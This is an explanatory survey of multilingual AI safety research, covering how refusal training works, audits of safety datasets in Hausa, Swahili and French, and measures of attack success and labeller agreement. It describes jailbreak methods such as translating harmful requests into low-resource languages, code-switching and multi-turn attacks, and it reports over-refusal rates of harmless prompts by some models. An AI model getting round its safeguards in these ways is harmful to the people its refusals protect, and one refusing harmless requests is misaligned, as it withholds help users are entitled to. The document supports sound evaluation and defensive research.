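# Multilingual safety evaluation of AI training data and of jailbreak robustness across languages

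## What are safety data, jailbreaks and low-resource languages?

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and their developers train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Safety data are the prompts, responses, labels and preferences that developers use to teach a model how to handle harmful requests, or to test whether it learned. People wrote or labelled most of this material in English. Multilingual safety evaluation examines how good the data are in other languages and whether models still refuse harmful requests in those languages.

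*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found about ten times as much safety work on English as on Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language. It also examined 24 leading models with published system reports. Twenty of these models had wide multilingual support, but only five reports mentioned safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) in several languages. Some developers may have done this work without reporting it, but users have no way to tell.

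### How a model learns to refuse

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns grammar, facts and whole languages at this stage, along with harmful knowledge. Safety work during pretraining is mostly filtering the text. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that current filters often combine language identification, quality checks and toxicity classifiers, and that they can misjudge local idioms, dialect and slurs that a community has reclaimed. The labelled examples used to train those classifiers are also safety data.

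Developers next use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on a far smaller set of example conversations that pair each prompt with the answer the developer wants. The safety data at this stage are harmful prompts paired with refusals. A careful developer also includes harmless prompts that sound alarming, paired with helpful answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse every question that mentions a knife.

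Preference training usually follows. The model produces two or more answers to one prompt, a person or another model marks the better one, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a scoring model on these choices and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. In a safety example, the preferred answer might be a refusal rather than harmful instructions, or a useful answer rather than a needless refusal. Dan and colleagues note that preference data remain concentrated in a few well-resourced languages.

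*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the multilingual problem to the order in which models are trained. A model learns its languages in pretraining, but the later safety stages have dealt mainly with English. It may therefore be able to answer a dangerous question in Swahili after training on hardly any Swahili refusals, and whatever protects Swahili speakers has to carry over from English.

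Customer fine-tuning and guard models fall outside this sequence. Customers often fine-tune a finished model, and even harmless changes can make it less safe. Dan and colleagues cite an experiment in which teaching a model a new low-resource language, with no harmful examples, weakened its refusals. Many developers also add a guard model, a separate classifier with its own training data that screens prompts or answers for harm. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) mentions one that covers 17 languages and another that covers 119, with multilingual data that relies substantially on machine translation of English material.

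### Refusals, jailbreaks and over-refusal

A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, and it need not involve skill or bad intent. Deng and colleagues distinguish intentional jailbreaks, where an attacker combines a foreign language with malicious instructions, from unintentional ones, where someone asks in their own language and the safeguard fails to trigger. The unintentional kind became widely known in 2023, when Yong, Menghini and Bach got past refusals by translating the request in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*.

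Other jailbreaks use multi-turn attacks, which spread a request over several messages that each look innocent alone. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) contrasts these with single-turn attacks, which put the whole request into one prompt. Attackers also use code-switching, which means mixing two or more languages in one message. Millions of bilingual people do the same every day, so it is hard to treat as a warning sign.

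Over-refusal is the opposite failure: refusing a harmless request. It can also vary by language. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark, found that GPT-4o declined 1.5% of open-ended questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu, but none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% across all nine languages, so the problem has become small for this kind of question.

A low jailbreak rate can conceal excessive refusal of harmless prompts, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect jailbreak score but be useless. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on translated harmful prompts and on harmless prompts with similar wording. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of the harmful prompts but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones.

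### Good data do not guarantee a safe model

Safety evaluation can mean evaluating the data or the trained model, and people easily confuse the two. Evaluating the data means checking whether the labels are correct, whether the set covers the harms that matter in the language, whether a native speaker would write that way, and whether the set contains harmful content it shouldn't, such as dangerous instructions labeled "safe". Evaluating the model means checking whether it refuses harmful requests in every language its users speak, without refusing harmless ones.

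Neuwinger and colleagues examined both safety data and models. They built MSafeTemp, a collection of machine-generated prompts in up to 60 languages, and had safety experts who were native or fluent speakers rate a sample in 11 of them. The experts rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels, but with only 65% of the "benign" ones. These ratings assess the data and don't predict how safely models answer. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, for example, gave harmful answers to none of the 200 original English prompts but to 13.7% of the translated versions.

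The quality of a model's safety data in a language does not always match its resistance to jailbreaks in that language. A flawless Swahili dataset may have little effect because it is a tiny fraction of the model's training data, or because later fine-tuning undoes its effect. A model with poor Swahili safety data may still refuse well because its English training carries over, or it may only look safe because its Swahili is too weak to produce a usable harmful answer.

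Bad test data also make a model's scores less reliable. If native speakers think about a third of the supposedly harmless prompts are in fact harmful, a model may be wrongly penalized for refusing those prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues concede this about their own over-refusal figures. It makes the 31.8% above less reliable as an absolute number, but probably doesn't weaken the contrast with Olmo, which refused 4.6% of the same kind of prompt.

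### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or little labelled data. Many papers measure this using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. In *ChatGPT Beyond English*, Lai, Ngo and colleagues (2023) sorted languages by their share of the archive: high-resource above 1%, medium from 0.1% to 1%, low from 0.01% to 0.1%, and extremely low below that. Deng and colleagues merged the bottom two groups, giving the common convention that a language below 0.1% is low-resource.

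The share is a rough measure. Common Crawl runs language-detection software over its HTML pages and records each page under the first language the software returns, so a page that mixes Swahili and English counts towards only one of them. Common Crawl also says its archive has always leaned towards English.

Whether Swahili counts as low-resource depends on the measure. Marx and Dunaiski put its crawl share at 0.0095%, far below the low-resource cutoff, and call it low-resource, as do Deng and colleagues. The original four-tier scheme would class it as extremely low-resource. Swahili's share of websites is also small: less than 0.1% in July 2026, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Swahili as content language broken down by server-side programming languages* (2026). *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) classes both Swahili and Amharic as low-resource. But *Minionese* (2026),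 a jailbreak benchmark, places Swahili in a "mid-low" tier with Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) call it mid-resource because it has more safety datasets, and more varied ones, than Hausa. They acknowledge that crawl share would put both languages in the same tier.

Hindi's classification depends on the measure. It is high-resource in the older taxonomy used by Yong, Menghini and Bach, which considers labelled and unlabelled data separately, but medium-resource by its share of crawled web data. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) notes that there is no agreed cut-off. The paper also tries dividing a language's share of websites by its share of the world's native speakers, but this ratio leaves out second-language speakers, of whom Swahili has a great many.

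The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much data a language has. *Lost in Translation* (2023) ranks Hindi, Bengali and Indonesian as medium-resource, although each has hundreds of millions of speakers. According to the same report, web text in less-resourced languages is more often pornographic, nonsensical or not language at all, and the clean remainder often comes from Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary records. A model that learned a language from such sources was presumably trained on little of its everyday speech and few of its insults.

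A single "low" tier also groups languages with very different amounts of text. The training corpus in *AfriqueLLM* (2026) contains about 2.9 billion tokens (word pieces) of Swahili, 0.35 billion of isiZulu and 0.27 billion of isiXhosa. All three languages fall below the 0.1% line, yet the corpus has roughly eleven times as much Swahili as isiXhosa. An average over "low-resource languages" therefore means little unless the reader knows which languages it includes.

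### Where the sentences come from

A language slice is the part of a multilingual dataset that is in one language. Onuoha and colleagues insist on judging each slice separately, because the French and Hausa slices of one dataset may have quite different histories, or provenance. The annotation source is whoever wrote or labelled the data: crowd workers, students, community experts, a model, or the staff of a supplier (a company that a model developer pays to write, translate or label data).

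Suppose the goal is to build the Swahili part of a dataset. An American writes a harmless question, "How long should I roast a turkey for Thanksgiving?"

- Translated: a person or a machine puts exactly this into Swahili. The grammar may be perfect, but the question is still about an American holiday.
- Transcreated: a native speaker translates and also adapts, so that it now asks how long to simmer pilau for Eid.
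- Native: a cook in Mombasa wants to know about her Eid pilau and types the question in Swahili. No English original ever existed.
- Synthetic: a language model, asked for everyday cooking questions in Swahili, generates one about pilau.

The last three could be identical word for word, so a buyer who has only the finished text may be unable to determine its provenance, meaning how it was produced.

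Some datasets don't fit a single category, so Dan and colleagues use a fifth label, "mixed", for those assembled from several sources. "Human-written" is an especially ambiguous description. The new prompts in *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark, were written by people in English, then translated and culturally localised into seven African languages. The Swahili prompts can therefore be called human-written even though they weren't originally written in Swahili.

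### Measuring attacks and agreement

The basic score for a model is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ harmful prompts tried

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to the same 75 harmful prompts in several languages. It gave unsafe answers to none of the 75 prompts in English (0%) and to eight in Swahili (10.7%). With so few prompts, an observed rate of 0% is uncertain. On the 50 prompts in the note's standard subset, the confidence interval around 0% extends up to 7.1%.

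Harmful answers are often identified by a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. Many answers are neither harmful nor a refusal, so Deng and colleagues grade them as safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or off-topic). Their results for Vicuna, an early open model without specific safety tuning, show why the invalid category matters. On 315 Bengali prompts, Vicuna gave 74 unsafe answers, 6 safe ones and 235 invalid ones (counts calculated from the published percentages). Its attack success rate was therefore 23.5% in Bengali, well below its 57.1% in English, even though 74 of its 80 valid Bengali answers were unsafe.

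A variant, the conditional bypass rate, is the share of prompts answered safely in English that the model answers unsafely in another language. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 prompts safely in English, and 12 of those 80 draw harmful answers in Swahili. The rate is 12 ÷ 80 = 15%. The rate excludes the other 20 prompts because the model already answered them unsafely in English.

For labels, the usual score is Cohen's kappa, the agreement between two labellers after removing what chance alone would produce:

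kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label 100 prompts and agree on 90. If each labels half of them harmful, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. If each labels only 10 harmful, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. So a supplier's claim of "90% agreement" is hard to interpret unless the supplier also reports how many prompts each person labeled harmful.

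Kappa measures how consistently two labellers agree, and they can agree on a wrong label. Deng and colleagues reported a high kappa of 0.86 between human graders and GPT-4 as a judge. But both were reading Google's English translation of the answers, so a translation error would have misled both without lowering the kappa.

Researchers generally use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more than two labellers or when some labellers skipped some items. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is read much like kappa, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning agreement no better than chance.

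## How can safety data be audited one language at a time?

Two literature reviews have counted how much safety work exists outside English. Yong and colleagues searched abstracts from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops for the words "safe" and "safety", then recorded by hand which languages each paper studied. About 28% of the nearly 300 hits were unrelated to language-model safety, leaving 218 papers for the yearly counts. Papers on English alone rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while papers that covered at least one other language rose from 1 to 35. The gap between the two counts widened, as Yong and colleagues say, but the second group's share of the papers was about 23% in both 2023 and 2024.

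Few of those papers look closely at one language. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one, which covered about 30 languages. Yong and colleagues use one study's harmlessness scores to show how an average over languages can mislead. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2, 85.6 to 82.2, but scored 62.6 in its worst language, while PaLM-2 scored 70.1 in its own worst.

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed datasets rather than papers, recording 23 pieces of information about each of 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of the datasets, 113 were in English only and ten in Chinese only. One covered 106 languages by machine-translating English test cases, while the other 143 together covered 31, so a language count can depend heavily on one translated dataset. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their material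 from older ones, up from 10 of 43 in 2023.

A developer who needs Hausa data can't learn from either review whether the Hausa part of a particular dataset is good. Röttger and colleagues also included only publicly downloadable datasets, so their review omits any that were announced but never released.

Data statements (Bender and Friedman, 2018) and datasheets (Gebru and colleagues, 2021) are templates for documenting datasets. Creators answer fixed questions about where the text came from, who labelled it and what it is suitable for. Onuoha and colleagues build on both, but point out that creators usually answer once for the whole collection rather than separately for each language. XTREMESPEECH, a collection of extreme speech from four countries, has a full data statement, but the labellers of its Kenyan Swahili portion agreed not much more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.13).

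### How the slice audit works

In August 2026 Onuoha and colleagues published an audit of 21 resources containing Hausa, Swahili or French, which they chose to represent low-, mid- and high-resource languages. Some resources contain two of these languages, so the audit has 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French.

The auditor fills in the same 31 fields for every slice, which were developed from the datasheet questions. These fields cover the dataset's identity, languages, provenance, included harms, labelling, format and size, and terms of access. The auditor also records the reason for each judgement.

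The form records who wrote the text separately from whether a native speaker reviewed it, because one doesn't imply the other. The Hausa prompts in *TukaBench* are translations that native speakers corrected. *LSR*, a 2026 benchmark by Godwin Abuh Faruna, has 14 test prompts that its author wrote directly in Hausa, but no independent native speaker reviewed them. The auditor copies each dataset's harm labels word for word before mapping them to six shared categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. Readers who disagree with the mapping can then redo it.

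The auditor checks the sources in a fixed order:

1. The paper's methods section and its tables for each language.
2. The linked repository or dataset card.
3. The released files themselves, which the auditor opens and counts.

If the paper's table and the release disagree, the table takes precedence on how people made the data, and the release on what is available. The team found several of its own early mistakes this way. It had listed one dataset under Hausa that contains no Hausa, and had mistaken two others for native writing when the methods sections described machine translation from English.

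Three counting rules prevent inflated totals. A dataset counts once, however many languages it covers. A new test of existing prompts doesn't count as a dataset, which removes the study by Marx and Dunaiski and leaves 20 datasets. A dataset made by re-labelling older text also counts once, and the auditor traces its sources to avoid counting the same text twice.

Finally, the auditor rates each slice for six kinds of gap, from none to severe. Onuoha and colleagues summarise the ratings by language as follows:

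| Gap | What makes it worse | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Less native writing, more unreviewed machine translation | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Labelling agreement | A missing, pooled or low figure | Mixed | Severe | Moderate |
| Access | Gated, request-only or unreleased data | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Harm coverage | Harm categories with no native data | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
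| Reuse | Text shared with other audited datasets | Mild | Severe | Mild |
| Measured quality | A low score in a study that compares languages | Below threshold | Above threshold | Not measured |

### What the slices contain

A larger share of the data slices are native in Hausa and Swahili than in French, but the native data in the two African languages are narrow. Five of the seven Hausa slices and five of the ten Swahili slices are native, compared with three of the eight French slices. The native Hausa data cover only hate speech and harassment, and nearly all the native text in both African languages comes from Twitter. No Hausa slice uses Ajami, the Arabic-derived script in which some people write the language.

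Neither Hausa nor Swahili has any native data on self-harm or sexual content. Onuoha and colleagues found no Hausa data on self-harm, not even a translation. They consider the lack of native data on these subjects the most worrying gap in the audit, because people often refer to them through local idiom and euphemism, which prompts translated from English are likely to miss.

French has native data for four of the six categories, all except misinformation and extremism. Swahili also has native data for four, including misinformation, for which researchers collected tweets around an election. Hausa has native data for two.

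*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) fills part of the gap with a newer dataset of about 1,000 test prompts each in Hausa and Swahili. It has a category for sexual content but no separate one for self-harm. A model wrote the prompts in English, software translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations, so they still aren't native data under the audit's definition.

Only 6 of the 25 slices have their own published agreement figure. Hausa's figures are fairly high, at 0.75 in AfriHate, a hate-speech collection, and 0.66 in AfriSenti, a collection of tweets labelled for sentiment. Swahili's vary the most, from 0.13 in XTREMESPEECH to about 0.55 in both AfriHate and a set of political hate speech. The one French figure is a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.47.

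These numbers aren't fully comparable. The two Hausa figures are free-marginal kappas, which assume that someone guessing would pick every label equally often. In the earlier example where each person labelled only 10 of 100 prompts harmful, the ordinary kappa was 0.44, but the free-marginal version, which sets chance agreement at 0.50, gives 0.80 for the same labels. The difference in formulas could therefore explain part of the gap between 0.75 and 0.13. Comparing the two AfriHate slices, 0.75 for Hausa and 0.55 for Swahili, is probably fairer.

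Agreement figures also depend on how the prompts were written and labelled. Azime and colleagues report alphas of 0.989 for Hausa and 0.987 for Swahili on whether a prompt is safe. But when a language had low agreement, they told its labellers and asked them to review their answers, and the published figures were calculated after that review. The prompts may also have been easy to sort, because the model that wrote them was instructed to make each one either safe or unsafe.

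The most serious access failures are all in Hausa datasets. The repository for NaijaOffens, a set of offensive tweets, lists 17,150 tweets, but its data folder doesn't exist. Another set of offensive posts is available only on request, and its paper doesn't give its size. The *TukaBench* paper describes 986 Hausa items, but the release held only 300 when Onuoha and colleagues checked. It lacked AfriJail, the culturally grounded prompts that people wrote for the benchmark. The remaining items were apparently adapted from an existing English benchmark, so the release contained little of what was new. The link works and the dataset card looks normal, so users would have to count the items to notice the gap.

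### One pipeline, two translation scores

The audit's only direct measurement of quality across languages comes from *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for guard models. It is based on questions that African experts, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders, wrote for a Google project. Each entry pairs a policy, which is a list of rules for an assistant, with a conversation that follows or breaks those rules. One Nigerian question is whether to become a pastor, since pastors seem to live in luxury. Under its policy, the assistant must not present the job as a path to quick wealth.

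GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each English question, and two other models wrote the conversations. Google Translate then translated everything into the African languages. A GPT-based metric scored the translations in the test set from 0 to 100. To choose a cut-off, one native speaker each of Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo compared 20 translated pairs with the English. The team concluded that translations scoring at least 70 reliably preserved the meaning.

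Hausa and Swahili both did well on conversations, at 93.31 and 96.99. On policies, Swahili scored 93.30 and Hausa only 66.37. Onuoha and colleagues call this a controlled comparison, because both languages went through the same steps with the same amount of checking. They conclude that equal treatment can still produce unequal data. That seems right, and the conversation scores show that Google Translate can handle Hausa in general. But they also treat the difference as evidence of a resource-level gap, and the scores for the other languages make that doubtful:

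| Language | Country | Mean policy score | Test pairs scored | Test pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewe | Ghana | 95.33 | 345 | 345 |
| Akan | Ghana | 94.70 | 313 | 313 |
| Swahili | Kenya | 93.30 | 435 | 435 |
| Zulu | South Africa | 82.85 | 344 | 318 |
| Xhosa | South Africa | 69.68 | 391 | 263 |
| Hausa | Nigeria | 66.37 | 468 | 278 |
| Luganda | Uganda | 62.08 | 166 | 74 |
| Yoruba | Nigeria | 54.32 | 317 | 144 |
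| Nyanja | Malawi | 48.61 | 144 | 39 |
| Igbo | Nigeria | 42.62 | 388 | 98 |

Akan and Ewe score higher than Swahili, although Akan, at least, has far less text online. Azime and colleagues list 25 megabytes of web text for Twi, a variety of Akan, compared with 630 for Hausa and 2,400 for Swahili. If scores followed the amount of text, Akan, Hausa and Swahili would rank in nearly the opposite order.

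The scores follow country more closely. Both Ghanaian languages score near 95, and all three Nigerian ones score below 70. The Hausa material concerns Nigeria and the Swahili material concerns Kenya, so the two translations started from different English policies. Perhaps the Nigerian policies were harder to translate. The metric could also be unreliable, since a model with limited ability in Ewe may miss translation mistakes, and guard models performed poorly on Ewe despite its high score. Translating one set of policies into every language and having native speakers grade the results would distinguish between these explanations.

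The 66.37 average was also calculated before filtering. Abdullahi and colleagues kept a test pair only if both its policy and its conversation scored above 70, which removed 190 of the 468 Hausa pairs (41%) and none of the Swahili ones. The Hausa test set that people use is therefore smaller, but its quality is higher than the average suggests.

The training data are more of a concern. To save money, the team scored only the test set, so the 1,656 Hausa training entries never went through this filter. If they resemble the test pairs, roughly 670 of them would fall below the threshold. Someone who fine-tunes a guard model on these entries would be using the part of the dataset with the weakest checks.

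### Four datasets from one pool of tweets

Swahili has more slices in the audit than French, partly because researchers have repeatedly relabelled the same tweets. Onuoha and colleagues trace the overlap to three collections: AfriSenti, the election-misinformation set PolitiKweli, and Ombui and colleagues' older corpus of Kenyan hate speech. The Swahili slice of AfriHate combines the negative tweets from AfriSenti with material from the other two, all relabelled for hate and abuse. Onyango and colleagues also merged and relabelled the same three sources to build a dataset of political hate speech, with a reported total of 101,014 items.

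AfriSenti, PolitiKweli, AfriHate and the Onyango set each have their own labelling scheme, but they share many tweets. Their combined total of about 131,000 Swahili and Swahili-English items therefore counts many tweets more than once, and a model that did well on two of the four datasets would not have passed two independent tests.

The overlap varies from pair to pair. By the audit's figures, AfriSenti's Swahili slice and PolitiKweli together hold fewer than 10,000 items, so they can account for less than a tenth of the Onyango set. Most of that set must come from the Ombui corpus, which isn't one of the 25 slices. Some items are repeated, but it would take a tweet-by-tweet comparison to know how many.

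Reusing a corpus can also pass on its flaws. One sentiment corpus in the audit had its offensive posts deleted during collection, so anyone who re-labels it for hate speech will lack some of the most relevant examples. But several sets of labels for the same tweets would let researchers measure how much a harm judgement depends on the labelling scheme. Reuse causes a different problem in French, where several benchmarks translate prompts from a shared English pool, so their results can look like independent confirmation even though they partly repeat the same test.

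### Why only some gaps follow resource level

Provenance and access get steadily worse from French to Swahili to Hausa. Onuoha and colleagues argue that resource level limits how much independent, well-checked data a research community can produce. This fits the gaps in both provenance and access, since writing native prompts requires paid speakers and maintaining a release requires staff time. Resource level doesn't determine which topics the community works on, which explains why Swahili has native misinformation data from a Kenyan election while French has no native misinformation data.

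Agreement depends heavily on the task. XTREMESPEECH asked its labellers to separate derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech, using a scale designed for several countries. Onuoha and colleagues think the low kappa reflects categories that local people don't share, rather than careless labellers. They also mention a case in which the researchers published no agreement figure because they had limited repeat labelling for an ethical reason, to spare people from reading abuse. A small pool of labellers makes that choice more likely.

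How much data is reused depends on the habits of a research community. Reuse happens when many projects draw on a few early collections, and it could happen in a high-resource language too.

The evidence for any general rule about resource level is weak, because each level contains only one language. Five of the six gaps have ratings for all three languages. If the order of severity were random, with no ties, each of these five would have a one in six chance of following the order French, Swahili, Hausa, and at least two would do so about 20% of the time. The two gaps that follow this order could therefore easily do so by coincidence, or because of something particular to Hausa.

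### How reliable is the audit?

One person rated each slice, and the team reviewed only the cases that the rater had flagged. Onuoha and colleagues didn't measure how often two auditors would agree, which they admit is awkward because their study criticises others for the same omission. They release the completed forms with a reason for every judgement, so anyone can dispute a rating.

Most of the ratings are ordinal judgements, and some don't follow the stated rules. Severity for harm coverage is supposed to depend on how many categories lack native data, but Swahili is rated moderate and French mild, even though each lacks native data for two categories. The team also reports dropping NaijaOffens because nobody can obtain it, but still lists it among the audited slices and counts it in the total of 25. These errors don't change the main findings, but they are a reason to treat the severity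 ratings as rough.

The search wasn't exhaustive either. The team followed citations and ran targeted searches, and expects to have missed some Hausa and Swahili resources. For example, the audit omits the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, which is 33.4% Swahili and 21.6% Hausa. GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, built it through a public challenge. "No native self-harm data" therefore means none in the 25 slices, and some could exist elsewhere. The findings about releases will also date quickly, since the missing AfriJail prompts could be released at any time.

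The argument is weakest where it links data to model behaviour. Onuoha and colleagues note that developers have largely blocked attacks that translate a single prompt into a low-resource language, but multi-turn attacks still work. The only multi-turn content safety data they found in Hausa and Swahili were the machine-written, machine-translated conversations in UbuntuGuard. They suggest that limited data explain the remaining weakness, but call this a correspondence rather than proof. They also accept that developers may have neglected such data because nobody had yet demonstrated the attack.

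A shortage of safety data can't fully explain why multi-turn attacks succeed, because they work about as often in English, which has far more safety data. Most of the native single-turn data in Hausa and Swahili also consists of labelled tweets. These are useful for training a hate-speech classifier, but they contain no refusals for a chat model to learn from, so they seem unlikely to have fixed the weakness to single-prompt attacks. An experiment could test whether the shortage contributes by training two copies of a model on the same safety data, adding native multi-turn conversations in Hausa for only one of them, and attacking both in Hausa.

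## How much depends on who writes and labels the data?

The people who write the prompts largely determine which harms a dataset contains. The choice of labellers matters more for politics, religion and insults, where careful people disagree, than for plain requests for help with a crime.

| Annotation source | Good at | Weak at |
|---|---|---|
| Native red-teamers | Local harms, slang and insults with no English original | Volume, and matching prompts across languages |
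| Professional translators | Keeping one set of prompts comparable across languages | Harms missing from the English set |
| Crowd workers | Many separate judgements of each item | Specialist questions, and languages with few workers |
| Students | Work that a university can train and supervise | Representing older or less educated speakers |
| Legal experts | Checking that a rule matches the law | Harms that the law doesn't cover |
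| Open contests | Large numbers of varied attacks | Even coverage of languages and harms |
| Models | Volume, and text that people shouldn't have to write | Local knowledge |

None of the datasets described below includes a comparison of students and professional translators on the same task, so those two rows are based on common sense rather than findings.

### What different writers supply

Paid native speakers wrote 7,419 harmful prompts in eight languages for the Aya red-teaming dataset (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024, *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*). Each writer also translated the prompt into English without Google Translate, chose from nine categories of harm, and marked the harm as global or local. The guidelines give bomb-making as a global example. One local example is a mother who calls her baby a "little monkey", which is affectionate in some languages but very offensive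 in Persian. A translator working from an English list of harmful prompts would probably never produce this example.

About a third of the prompts are labeled local, but the share ranges from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The writers may have chosen different subjects or understood the label differently. According to the guidelines, many submissions got the label wrong. In the paper, a harm is local if understanding it takes cultural knowledge, but the form had writers mark whether the prompt was harmful *only* in specific cultures. A slur against a local minority takes cultural knowledge to understand, but is arguably harmful everywhere.

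Having native speakers write the prompts also makes languages harder to compare, since a model might do worse in Hindi only because the Hindi writers wrote nastier prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues therefore built a second test set by translating the English prompts into the other languages. They also needed more training data than the writers had supplied, so they had a model rephrase 100 prompts per language.

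Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) combined native, translated and transcreated text in *LinguaSafe*, a benchmark of 45,000 entries in 12 languages. The native text comes from forums, social media and other online sources. Two guard models filtered this text to keep only harmful content, so it may lack local insults that the models didn't detect.

For the transcreated entries, Google Translate or a language model produced drafts, a model scored them for accuracy and local fit, and a model revised the weak ones. Human reviewers then corrected the results. In random samples, the error rate in Bengali fell from 71% for plain model translation to 12%, and in Malay from 36% to 3%. However, the instructions allowed reviewers to make a prompt more toxic than the original but not less toxic, so a transcreated prompt may be harsher than its English source, which would make a model look worse in that language.

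Ning and colleagues report scores by language and type of harm, but not by how each prompt was produced, so readers can't tell from their results whether native prompts are harder for models than translated ones. If the released files record this information, using it to split the scores would be an easy and useful follow-up.

An open contest can attract far more writers. GSMA ran its African challenge with Zindi, a data-science competition platform, and 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks. About one in ten (4,216) made it into the benchmark. The organisers removed near-duplicates, had several judge models score each attack on a 20-point scale, and kept only attacks that worked repeatedly.

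This selection makes the benchmark good for finding weaknesses but poor for estimating how common they are. Every attack in it had already succeeded against a target model, so a high success rate on that same model is expected. Coverage also depends on who enters the contest. By GSMA's percentages, there are about 1,400 prompts in Swahili and 135 in Akan. The scale included cultural specificity, but GSMA mentions no human reviewers. A judge model that didn't recognise a Hausa insult could have marked down the kind of prompt the contest was meant to find.

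Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *BABELSAFE* from written policy instead. GPT-5 extracted safety rules from 17 laws, draft laws and policy documents, and models then wrote 51,000 queries and responses in 13 language settings. Legal professionals only checked whether the extracted rules preserved the meaning of the source. Three per language reviewed ten samples and gave an average score of 4.4 out of 5.

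The score supports the claim that the rules match the documents, but the documents differ widely in what they cover. The Chinese sources yielded 157 rules and the Turkish source only 10, while the rules for Dutch, German, Italian and Spanish all rely on the EU AI Act. Some rules concern duties such as monitoring an AI system or disclosing that AI made something. BabelSafe is therefore better suited to checking compliance with a written policy than to finding the harms that people in a country encounter.

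### When different people label the same text

Studies that give the same text to different groups are the best evidence of how much labels depend on the labeller, because the text doesn't vary. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared labels from several countries for 1,580 English posts. The labels differed between countries on 692 posts (44%). The most common reasons were sarcasm and the labellers' personal biases, and some posts required knowledge of another country's affairs.

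The 44% reflects labeling errors and the number of countries compared, as well as cultural difference. Suppose five countries label every post using identical standards, and each gets 5% of its labels wrong at random. At least one country would still differ from the others on about 23% of the posts. Adding more countries with the same standards and error rate would raise that 23%.

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) collected labels from 21 countries in eight cultural regions, with at least three people per region judging each item. *D3CODE* (2024) reports that regions disagreed more about items on Christians, Jews, Muslims, and lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender people than about randomly chosen items. Random mistakes alone wouldn't explain this pattern. The two papers' discussion sections share whole passages, so the studies probably shouldn't count as independent evidence.

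A person's country only roughly predicts their judgement. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that culture matters even in general safety datasets not designed to provoke cultural disagreement. But it also cites earlier work in which labellers' moral values, or their individual labelling habits, predicted safety labels better than broad demographic groups did. A developer therefore can't treat one Kenyan labeller's judgements as representative of Kenyans in general.

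Replacing people with a model can change the results more than any of this. Aakanksha and colleagues asked paid native speakers and GPT-4 to judge answers from four versions of a model in six languages. The native speakers called 56.7% of the original version's answers harmful, while GPT-4 called 30.8% harmful. For the safest version, the figures were 25.6% and 11.2%. Both ranked the four versions in the same order, so GPT-4 was good enough to choose between training methods. But if the native speakers were right, it would have been a poor way to estimate how often users see harmful answers.

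Aakanksha and colleagues describe agreement of 67% to 82% as high. It looks weaker after correcting for chance, with a kappa of only about 0.37 to 0.44 if the published rates describe the same answers.

### Error, unclear rules or real disagreement?

Labellers can disagree because someone made a mistake, because the instructions were unclear, or because they have different views about what is harmful. A kappa score does not distinguish between these causes, although each needs a different remedy.

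Raters' written explanations help identify scoring mistakes. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) examined the 50 Arabic answers on which raters differed most. One answer, to a parent who asked at what age a daughter could live with her boyfriend, received scores of 1, 1 and 5 out of 5. The study classed this disagreement as an error, although it looks like a clash of values, because one rater's explanation didn't support the score given. Only a few of the 50 cases were such errors. Most involved values, including 14 on politics and sect and 10 on religion, and all of this disagreement occurred within one language.

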